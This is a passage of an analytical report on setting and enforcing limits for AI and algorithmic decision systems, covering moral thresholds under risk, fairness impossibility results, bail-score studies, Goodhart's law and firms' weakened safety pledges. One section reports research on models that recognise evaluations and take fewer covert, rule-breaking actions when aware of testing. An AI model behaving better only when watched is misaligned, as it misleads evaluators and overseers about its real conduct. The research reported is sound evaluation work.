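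Averaging doesn't remove an error that all four assessors share, such as trust in the same misleading document. The city also has to average the results rather than accept the best one. Under the ordinary test, if a vendor may resubmit a system after every refusal, a system with a true value of 0.65 has a 50% chance of passing within four attempts.

### Prohibitions and uncertain acts

Many limits forbid an event, such as an unlawful arrest or a death, and nobody knows in advance whether a particular deployment will cause it. Moral philosophers have the same problem with absolute prohibitions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that such prohibitions have no satisfactory rule for uncertain cases. The argument runs roughly as follows:

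1. An absolute prohibition rules out a kind of act, however much good the act would do.
2. People often have to act without knowing whether their act is of that kind.
3. The prohibition could rule out any risk of such an act, only certainty, or any risk above a threshold.
4. If it rules out any risk, it forbids nearly everything. If it rules out only certainty, it forbids nearly nothing.
5. With a threshold, it can permit each of two acts and forbid the pair.
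6. If someone may do each of two acts whether or not they do the other, they may do both.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the prohibition has no workable rule. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out the same three options and applies them to courts. A ban on knowingly punishing the innocent would end criminal punishment if it required absolute certainty of guilt. If it required anything less, a state that ran courts for long enough would know that it was punishing some innocent people.

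Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* recounts Jackson and Smith's example of two skiers on separate paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The moral theory in question requires killing a murderer to save the victims, but absolutely forbids killing an innocent skier who is unaware of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory tolerates a 5% risk of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The theory then requires each shot considered separately. But it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. It would therefore seem to let a marksman kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

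### Replies to the argument

One reply is to apply the threshold separately to each person who might be wronged. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that the threshold then avoids the contradiction, if the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to their own 4% risk of being shot while innocent, but nobody can object to the 7.8% risk that at least one innocent skier is shot, because no individual faces that combined risk.

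A limit on the risk to each person suits many legal rights, which individuals hold. But when a system affects many people, small individual risks can add up to a great deal of harm. A benefits system with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly cutting off any given person would satisfy a strict individual limit, but in a country of ten million it would wrongly cut off about ten people.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, makes the same objection with a different case. A driver learns that using the car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill someone within an hour, although the risk to each person on Earth is about one in seven billion. Tenenbaum thinks the driver obviously may not use the car to go and buy running shoes, even though a risk that small to one known passenger would be acceptable.

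Tenenbaum's own reply is that risk changes what a person is doing. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, each with its own rule. The probabilities matter, but they don't determine which kind an act is. Tenenbaum says he is a poor driver and a very poor shot, so his passenger may be in more danger than someone he fires at from ten metres, but he counts only the shooting as endangering in the objectionable sense.

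On this view, a series of acts can itself be an act. Someone who takes a dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a severe allergy imposes a tiny risk, since the dog and the colleague would have to get stuck in a lift together. If the same person becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the risk on each trip is just as small, but the combined risk is no longer tiny. Tenenbaum accepts that every trip could be permissible and the whole series impermissible, and so rejects the sixth step of the argument.

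That is a sensible way for a regulator to think, because approving a class of systems is a policy whose total effect the regulator can foresee. It is harder to turn into a gate, because Tenenbaum holds that categories such as "endangering" have no exact cut-off, and two officials could place the same system in different categories.

Lazar (2018), in *In Dubious Battle*, rejects a threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt and would fit moral prohibitions into decision theory instead. The simplest version multiplies the badness of a breach by its probability and compares the result with the benefits. If a breach counts as −10,000 points and a deployment as +50, the deployment is acceptable at any risk below 0.5%. The result is the same for one deployment or a hundred identical ones, because expected harm and benefit grow in proportion, so the contradiction disappears.

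But benefits of 20,000 points would then justify a breach that is certain to occur. Tarsney objects that giving prohibitions finite values gives up most of what made them distinctive. In governance, the limit becomes a weight again. Lazar's *Anton's Game* (2016) also examines the approach's weaknesses, including how it handles tiny probabilities and repeated choices.

A more promising version puts a ceiling on how much benefits can count. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that no prohibition that judges an act only by its own risk can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving the same verdict on the same acts whether they are described separately or together. Two other kinds of rule can meet them. One is a ceiling on benefits. The other always minimises the expected wrong and considers benefits only to break ties, so a regulator that followed it would refuse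 a life-saving system if doing without the system were safer by one chance in a billion.

The other rule lets benefits add up more and more slowly towards a maximum. Suppose a breach counts as −100 and total benefits always stay below +1. No benefit can then justify a risk of 1% or more. A deployment with a 0.8% risk is acceptable if its benefits are worth at least 0.8. Two such deployments have a joint risk of almost 1.6%, which no benefit can justify, so approving one rules out approving the other.

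Lee-Stronach acknowledges that this needs a defence, since it isn't obvious why helping one person should count for less because others benefit too. He answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it.

Tarsney keeps the threshold and applies it to each choice separately. He derives a minimum standard from the principle that nobody should pick an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of moral value and more likely to reach some levels. In simple cases, this rules out an act once the chance that it breaks an absolute prohibition reaches 50%. Tarsney concedes that a judge who is 49% sure a defendant is innocent shouldn't convict, but a threshold strict enough to forbid this would need further justification. He also concedes that judging each choice separately has an awkward result for the skiers. A marksman who can shoot them individually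 is allowed to shoot both, but one who can only hit both or neither isn't allowed to shoot.

### A cap on each deployment and a budget for all of them

A regulator that caps the risk of every deployment at 1% is judging each choice separately. If it approves 100 independent deployments with a risk of 0.8% each, every one meets the cap, and the chance of at least one harm is:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55

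The expected number of harms is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if all 100 deployments used one model with one hidden fault, but then there would be a 0.8% chance of 100 harms at once. A regulator may fear that more than the scattered harms, even though the chance of at least one harm is far lower.

The cap also depends on what counts as one deployment. A vendor whose product has a 1.6% risk could split it into two products with 0.8% each, and both would pass.

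A shared risk budget closes this loophole. The regulator decides how much risk it will accept from all deployments together and deducts each system's share when it approves that system. Splitting a product gains nothing, because the parts use up as much of the budget as the whole. Adding the separate risks also never understates the chance of at least one harm, whether or not the systems' failures are correlated.

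With a risk budget of 10% a year, the regulator could approve 12 systems with a risk of 0.8% each, for a joint risk of about 9% if they are independent. With a budget of 1%, it could approve only one. To fit 100 systems into a 1% budget, each would need a risk of 0.01%, which is very hard to demonstrate. Even if every test faithfully reproduced a deployment, it would take 299 tests without harm to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

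Tarsney finds risk budgets implausible for individuals, because someone who has already taken other risks may be forbidden a risk that another person may take. Vendors could make the same complaint, since the thirteenth applicant might be turned away even if its system is as safe as the first applicant's. The objection is weaker against a regulator, which is one body making one policy, but the regulator still has to ration the budget fairly. Approving systems in the order they apply rewards speed, while approving those with the most benefit per unit of risk makes better use of the budget and lets benefits count, although only within a fixed total risk. Risk also adds up across annual budgets, so a 10% risk every year becomes a 65% risk over ten years.

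### Two fairness limits that cannot both hold

A system can also fail to meet one limit because meeting it would violate another. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

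| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (the false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend (the false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (the predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, though both had their arithmetic right. ProPublica argued that it was, because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was fair because black and white defendants who received it reoffended at similar rates, as the last row shows.

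Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two demands conflict. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

- The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − false negative rate) of them.
- For every correct flag, there are (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value wrong ones.
- The people it could wrongly flag number N × (1 − p).

Dividing the wrong flags by the people who could have received one gives:

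false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, each with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
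|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

To give the second group a false positive rate of 40% as well, the tool would have to wrongly flag 280 of the group's harmless members, and its predictive value for that group would fall to 39%. In Broward County, the base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if the predictive values and false negative rates had matched.

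The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, since both false positive rates are then zero. It also disappears if the tool never flags anyone correctly, but such a tool is useless.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan found a similar result in 2016 for tools that give each person a probability. Suppose the probabilities are accurate on average within each group, so that a group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose also that people who reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups, and people who don't have the same average score, x. Then each group must satisfy:

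p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

For given values of x and y, only one base rate solves this equation, unless prediction is perfect (x is 0 and y is 1). An imperfect tool therefore can't have the same x and y for two groups with different base rates.

These results concern exact equality, so allowing a tolerance may remove the conflict. In the two invented groups, a tool could correctly flag 280 people and wrongly flag 125 in the first, and correctly flag 210 and wrongly flag 140 in the second. It would then catch 56% of reoffenders in the first group and 70% in the second, with false positive rates of 25% and 20% and predictive values of 69% and 60%. In each pair, the lower figure is at least four fifths of the higher. A real tool could reach these figures only if it predicted well enough. It might also need a different cut-off for each group, which could breach a rule against treating individuals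 differently by race.

If the tolerance has to be tight, the authority must decide which measure is the limit, as Amsterdam had to when it built a model to select welfare applicants for investigation. An equal false positive rate means that innocent people in one group are no more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in another. If predictive value is equal, a judge can read the label the same way for everyone. The base rate also needs checking, because the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the policing.

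### When no option meets every limit

When no candidate passes, refusing them all is safe only if the existing arrangement meets the limits. A city that turns down every AI system because of unequal error rates may go back to officials whose error rates nobody has measured. It should test the existing process against the same limits as the candidates.

If that process fails too, the city has to choose between breaches. A plain threshold doesn't help, because a 1% cap forbids an option with a 2% risk and one with a 40% risk alike. Lee-Stronach objects to thresholds for this reason, since a sensible rule for a forced choice would require the less wrongful option when the two are otherwise equally good. A procedure can provide for such cases in advance, for example by naming the limit that gives way first, requiring the option with the smallest breach, and allowing only a senior official to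 approve it, for a short period. The record should then state that the system breached a limit, because calling it compliant would loosen the limit for the next case without openly changing it.

The city can also look for options that nobody has proposed yet. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, suggest mixing the existing ones at random, for instance by sending some cases to one model and the rest to another. Each stakeholder gives every option a value from 0 to 1 and accepts a mix if its average value reaches that stakeholder's minimum. In one of their examples, no single option satisfies everyone but a mix does:

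| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | 25% / 60% / 15% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The stakeholders don't have to state these numbers. A program proposes a mix, and each stakeholder says only whether it is acceptable. When someone rejects it, the program tests mixes of an option that person accepts and one they reject to find the proportion at which their answer changes, which is their limit. It then looks for a mix that satisfies all the limits it has found. The search always ends with an acceptable mix or a proof that none exists. For example, if two stakeholders each insist that a different option handle at least 60% of cases, no mix can satisfy both. Given such a proof, Choo and colleagues would stop searching and design a safer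 option.

This works well for limits on averages, such as total energy use or the overall error rate. It doesn't work for a limit that protects each individual, because good outcomes for some people can offset bad ones for others in the average. In the example, Stakeholder 3's minimum is 0.3, but 85% of cases go to options that Stakeholder 3 values at 0.2. Whenever a mix is needed because no single option is acceptable to everyone, every case goes to an option that at least one stakeholder would have rejected. If Stakeholder 3 is defending a legal right to privacy, the mix can meet the minimum on average and still violate the rights of people whose data leaked.

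Random assignment also makes decisions harder to reproduce, because the city would have to record which option handled each case.

### When a panel votes

A panel of reviewers can run into trouble even if the limits are compatible and every reviewer reasons correctly. Suppose a system must meet both a safety limit and a privacy limit, and three reviewers vote:

| | Meets the safety limit? | Meets the privacy limit? | Approve? |
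|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the panel votes on each limit, it finds by two votes to one that the system meets each of them, so it approves the system. The same panel refuses the system by two votes to one if it votes on the verdict instead. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can happen in a court whose judges vote on the elements of a case.

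Adding limits can make the contradiction starker. If five reviewers vote on five limits, each might find a breach of a different one. The system then passes every limit by four votes to one, although all five reviewers think the panel should refuse it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that the panel's answers are complete and consistent if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the reviewers, gives every reviewer equal influence and treats every question by the same rule. A panel therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements, usually by letting the votes on the limits determine the verdict or by voting only on the verdict.

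Which is better depends on the errors the panel most wants to avoid. Suppose each of three reviewers judges each limit correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Approves a system that meets both limits | Approves a system that breaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each limit | 80% | 9% |
| Majority vote on the verdict | 70% | 7% |
| Refuse if any reviewer finds a breach | 26% | 0.4% |

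Voting on each limit refuses fewer compliant systems than voting on the verdict, and it gives an auditor a finding to check for each limit. Voting on the verdict catches slightly more breaches, but the panel may have no agreed reason for a rejection. In the three-person example, a majority rejected the system even though no majority found that it breached any one limit. Letting any reviewer block approval is the most protective rule, but it would refuse about three quarters of compliant systems.

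The panel should choose its rule before it sees a case. Otherwise, a chair who has heard the reviewers' opinions could get either verdict by deciding which question to put to the vote.

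## What happens to scores and limits once decisions depend on them

Officials who receive a score can usually ignore it. The best evidence on how often they do comes from American bail decisions, where judges have used risk scores for years and researchers can compare thousands of similar cases. These scores rate people rather than AI systems, but AI oversight often follows the same steps, in which a formula produces a number, a threshold turns it into a recommendation, and a human decides.

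### Judges who can ignore the score

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require money bail. In many places, a tool scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Kentucky's judges already had such scores when a new policy added recommendations to them in June 2011. Judges were now supposed to set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores. The formula for the score stayed the same, and high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, served as the comparison group. Relative to them, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%.

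Part of that rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the score, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges were already using the score in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants just below the high-risk line.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it if the released defendant commits a crime. People charged with minor offences who had no risk factors are a good test of this, because the score gave judges no new information about them. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

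A recommendation can therefore change decisions even when the score behind it is uninformative or wrong. Albright cites earlier work on sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl, who found that errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentences judges imposed.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million cases and found that Kentucky's 2011 law changed how judges set bail but only slightly raised the share of defendants released. Over time, the judges returned to their old habits.

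The recommendations also did not make judges treat defendants with the same score alike. In an earlier draft of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) found that some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and that the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew. The gap can grow even if no judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose judges in two counties release 30% of moderate-risk defendants. After the reform, judges in the first county release 60% and those in the second still release 30%. If 80% of white defendants live in the first county and 80% of Black defendants live in the second, the release rate rises from 30% to 54% for white defendants but only to 36% for Black defendants.

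### Two randomised trials

Other researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment by showing its scores to judges in some cases and withholding them in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported early data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the score only if the case number was even. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, with defendants assigned at random. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

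| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Utah: no cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Utah: decision matched the tool's recommendation | 42% | 48% |

The score made almost no difference overall in Dane County. In Utah, seeing the tool's recommendation brought judges' decisions somewhat closer to it. When the tool recommended release without cash, judges still demanded cash from 72% of defendants, compared with 80% when they couldn't see the recommendation. The results may differ because Dane County already released most people without cash, so lenient advice could change fewer decisions. The Utah judges also decided from paper files, without a hearing, so they had less other information.

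The average effect in Dane County may combine opposite effects for women and men. Women were 5 percentage points more likely than men to avoid cash bail when the judge had no score, and 12 points more likely when the judge had one, although the tool doesn't use gender. With only 400 women in the data, chance could easily produce a change of that size, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

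### Whether overriding the score helps

Judges might have good reasons to depart from a score, since they often know things the formula leaves out. Simply comparing outcomes between judges who override the tool and judges who don't would be misleading, because judges who detain more people will see less crime among the few they release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and the most lenient judges released defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers observed how those defendants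 behaved and extrapolated from their behavior.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% of its recommendations overall. They still disagreed with the tool even though the city had been using such tools since the mid-2000s.

Overriding the tool mostly made decisions worse. At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random.

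The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

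A court that wanted to let only skilled judges override the score would have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still found most individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably who was skilled. An authority that approves a few dozen AI systems a year would have far fewer cases, and often no measured outcomes.

Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct barely changed. This fits Albright's idea that judges use recommendations partly as protection from blame.

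The finding about overrides may not hold everywhere. Further analysis of the Dane County trial found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The bail evidence as a whole supports asking officials to give reasons when they depart from a score, but not a general rule favoring either the official or the formula.

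Whether a score improves decisions also depends on how bad one considers each possible mistake. In the Utah trial, the more harm Imai and colleagues assumed cash bail does to the defendant and society, the more often they found that decisions made with the score were better than those made without it, because they were more lenient. The size of that harm can't be determined from the data.

They also object to what risk scores measure. A bail score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge doesn't intervene, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Suppose two people have the same score because each has a 40% risk of rearrest, but bail would cut the first person's risk to 10% and leave the second's unchanged.

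AI oversight has the same gap. Canada requires outside review for systems that score high on its questionnaire, but a high score is no evidence that the review will make a system safer. A department might do better to assign its reviewers to a moderately risky system with a fault they could fix.

### Four ways a measure stops working

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, describes four mechanisms behind this breakdown that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. These mechanisms need different remedies.

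The mildest problem is selection on noise. Suppose the true quality of AI systems follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and grading adds a bell-curve error with the same standard deviation. A system that scores 80 then has an expected quality of only 65, because grading error accounts, on average, for half of its 30-point lead over the mean. The city can correct for this, and the system with the highest score is still the best choice.

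Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the grading is exact, except that one system in a hundred gets 60 points too many because of a typing mistake or a forged certificate. Systems that score between 70 and 80 have an average quality of about 73. Almost all of those that score above 100 do so because of an error, and their average quality is about 53. A city that bought the top scorer would usually do worse than one that picked at random from those scoring between 70 and 80. The errors also make thresholds less reliable, since nearly a third of the systems scoring above 70 would be there by mistake.

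*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives this contrast mathematically for a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak. When they follow a power law, enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If the errors also have a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. So an authority should be more suspicious of an extraordinary score than of a good one, and should recheck it before relying on it.

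A correlation can also break down outside the range where it was observed. The city's housing score gives 100 points for a human review after zero days. Cutting the wait from 30 days to 6 probably helps applicants, but cutting it from one day to five minutes may mean that nobody reads the file, even though the score still rises. Measuring the wait more accurately won't solve this, because the five-minute figure may already be correct. The city would need to stop adding points for cuts below some number of days, or also measure the quality of the reviews.

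In another mechanism, the indicator correlates with the goal but does not cause it. If the city rewards thorough privacy documents because careful vendors tend to write them, careless vendors can hire someone to write them too.

The last mechanism is deliberate gaming, which needs someone who knows the rule and gains from a particular result.

### A cluster at the threshold in Colombia

Colombia built a national poverty index in the 1990s to decide who could receive social benefits. Interviewers recorded facts about each household, such as the condition of its home, and a formula turned them into a score. Households on the poor side of a threshold qualified.

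*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) identifies cheating mainly from the distribution of household poverty scores. Poverty varies gradually, so about as many households should score just below the eligibility threshold as just above it. A sharp break appeared exactly at the threshold when the government released the scoring formula to local officials, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Even before the release, some local politicians had timed the household interviews around elections.

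Keeping the formula secret would have made the scores harder to manipulate but also harder to check. A better response may be to publish the formula, have someone without a local interest verify the entries, and watch for scores clustering at the threshold.

The same check would work on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, where a department gets a 15% deduction once it reaches 62 mitigation points. If many departments scored 62 or 63 and few scored 60 or 61, auditors would have a reason to examine the files with 62 or 63 points. The cluster wouldn't prove dishonesty, since a department one point short might have added a real safeguard, as the rule encourages. A similar explanation is less plausible in Colombia, because many families' circumstances would have had to change by just enough to qualify just when officials learned the formula.

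### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a single number to identify the general-purpose AI models that need the most oversight. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer operations.

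Developers can estimate this number before they start training, and two people with the same records should arrive at similar figures, so it is far more reproducible than an expert's judgment of how dangerous a model is. But it measures the computation used in training rather than the model's ability, and as methods improve, the same ability takes less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, then two years after a model was trained at the threshold, a developer could match its performance with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the threshold.

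This can happen without anyone cheating. The measurement remains correct, but the abilities of models below the threshold no longer match what the legislators expected. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold for this reason. Anyone comparing models from different years would then need to know which threshold applied to each.

### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a count of operations, an AI model can respond to being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each at random, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

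Recognising a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen. They studied covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. When they changed the models' written reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, the models took fewer covert actions. Making the models less aware had the opposite effect.

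Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise. If it recognises every question in the test, it scores 99%, and every laboratory that repeats the test will get the same result. In real use, it will carry out 10% of harmful requests, ten times the rate the score implies. A larger test of the same kind would make the 99% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 90% refusal rate in real use.

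This model would therefore meet a floor of 95% refusals, even though its true rate in ordinary use is below that. Subtracting a margin for measurement error wouldn't help unless the margin also covered the difference between test and use. The score is evidence only of how the model behaves under conditions it can recognise. To learn more, an assessor needs tests that resemble real use closely enough, or evidence from real use.

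### Companies that rewrote their limits

A limit can also fail because the organisation that set it changes it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index, a set of grades from outside experts, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger lines. Reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

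The texts of two companies' frameworks support the finding, though the reviewers are not neutral about how cautious companies should be. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

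In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model in four risk categories and used the worst rating as the overall one, so a low rating in one category could not offset a high one in another. If a model was still at "critical", the highest level, after safeguards, OpenAI would not develop it further. The April 2025 version still required safeguards for such a model during development, not only before release. But it allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

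OpenAI attached conditions to this exception. It would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception easier to check than an unannounced change, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

An exception of this kind makes a company's minimum safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Suppose three companies each have safeguards rated 80 on some scale, and each may drop to just above any rival's level. If a fourth company releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40, the other three may all drop to 41 without breaking their own rules.

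The companies' argument has some force, because a pause by one developer prevents little harm if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. Still, a limit that depends on what competitors do isn't a hard limit. The second model may also reach different users or fail in different ways, and if ten companies each add a little to the existing risk, the total may be large.

Stelling and colleagues report that several other frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some companies had also weakened commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction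 or a retreat from a commitment.

Legal penalties may not fix this, because a company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise, but not for making a vague one, has a reason to be vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

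Executives at AI companies may also be able to override a limit, much as judges override a score. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear whether any body within Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have expressed support for slowing or pausing development under the right conditions. The institute says these conditions require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the proposals defines what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. If nobody can establish that the trigger has occurred, a company can support the limit without ever having to obey it.

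### Limits on military use

The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about his company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had kept the final decision.

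A rule that a human must decide is easy to verify, but it doesn't restrict what the human decides. An official who approves everything a system proposes satisfies it as well as one who examines each case. The bail studies show that the presence of a human may guarantee little. The Utah judges rejected most of the tool's lenient recommendations, while Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation protected them from blame. If the purpose is to prevent unlawful deaths, the company also needs a limit on the outcome, and enough information about how customers use its system to tell whether they have crossed that limit.

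### A government order without a published score

In June 2026, the US government stopped the release of an AI model without using any published threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

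Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A separate executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information later reported that the administration was refusing to release information about that framework.

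The order immediately forced a developer to withdraw its best products, which the companies' own pledges had not done. Discretion also let the government act on a danger that existing indicators might not have covered. Developers also can't aim just below a threshold that nobody has published.

Without published criteria, outsiders can't test the decision. With a published rule, another developer could work out whether its own model would face the same treatment, and a court could ask whether officials had applied the rule correctly. The restrictions on OpenAI's model may show that the government treats similar models alike, but outsiders can't establish that the two models were similar in the respects that mattered. They also can't check whether Anthropic's models met some standard on 1 July that they had failed 19 days earlier.

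## Inquiries and court cases on scoring systems that failed

Outsiders can't check the order against Anthropic's models, but investigators have examined several older decision systems in detail because they could demand documents, question officials or have tests run on real data. The four systems discussed here made or guided decisions about people, not AI. Each had a numerical rule and a limit that the rule should have stayed within.

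### Robodebt

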